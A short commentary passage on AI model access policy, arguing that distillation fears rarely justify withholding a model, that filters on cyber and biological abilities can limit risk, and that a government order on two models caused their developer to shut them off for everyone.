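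Fear of distillation alone is rarely a good commercial reason to withhold a model. The case for withholding is stronger when a model has dangerous abilities, because a few months' delay can prevent harm to people who aren't customers. A developer can also restrict only those abilities, by selling the model widely with filters on cyber and biological work that approved users can switch off. A distiller could still collect ordinary programming work from the model, but the filters would block much of the text on restricted subjects.

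Governments can also restrict access to models, but the June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to turn both models off for everyone. A rule that restricted particular uses or required checks on particular customers would have interrupted far less legitimate work.
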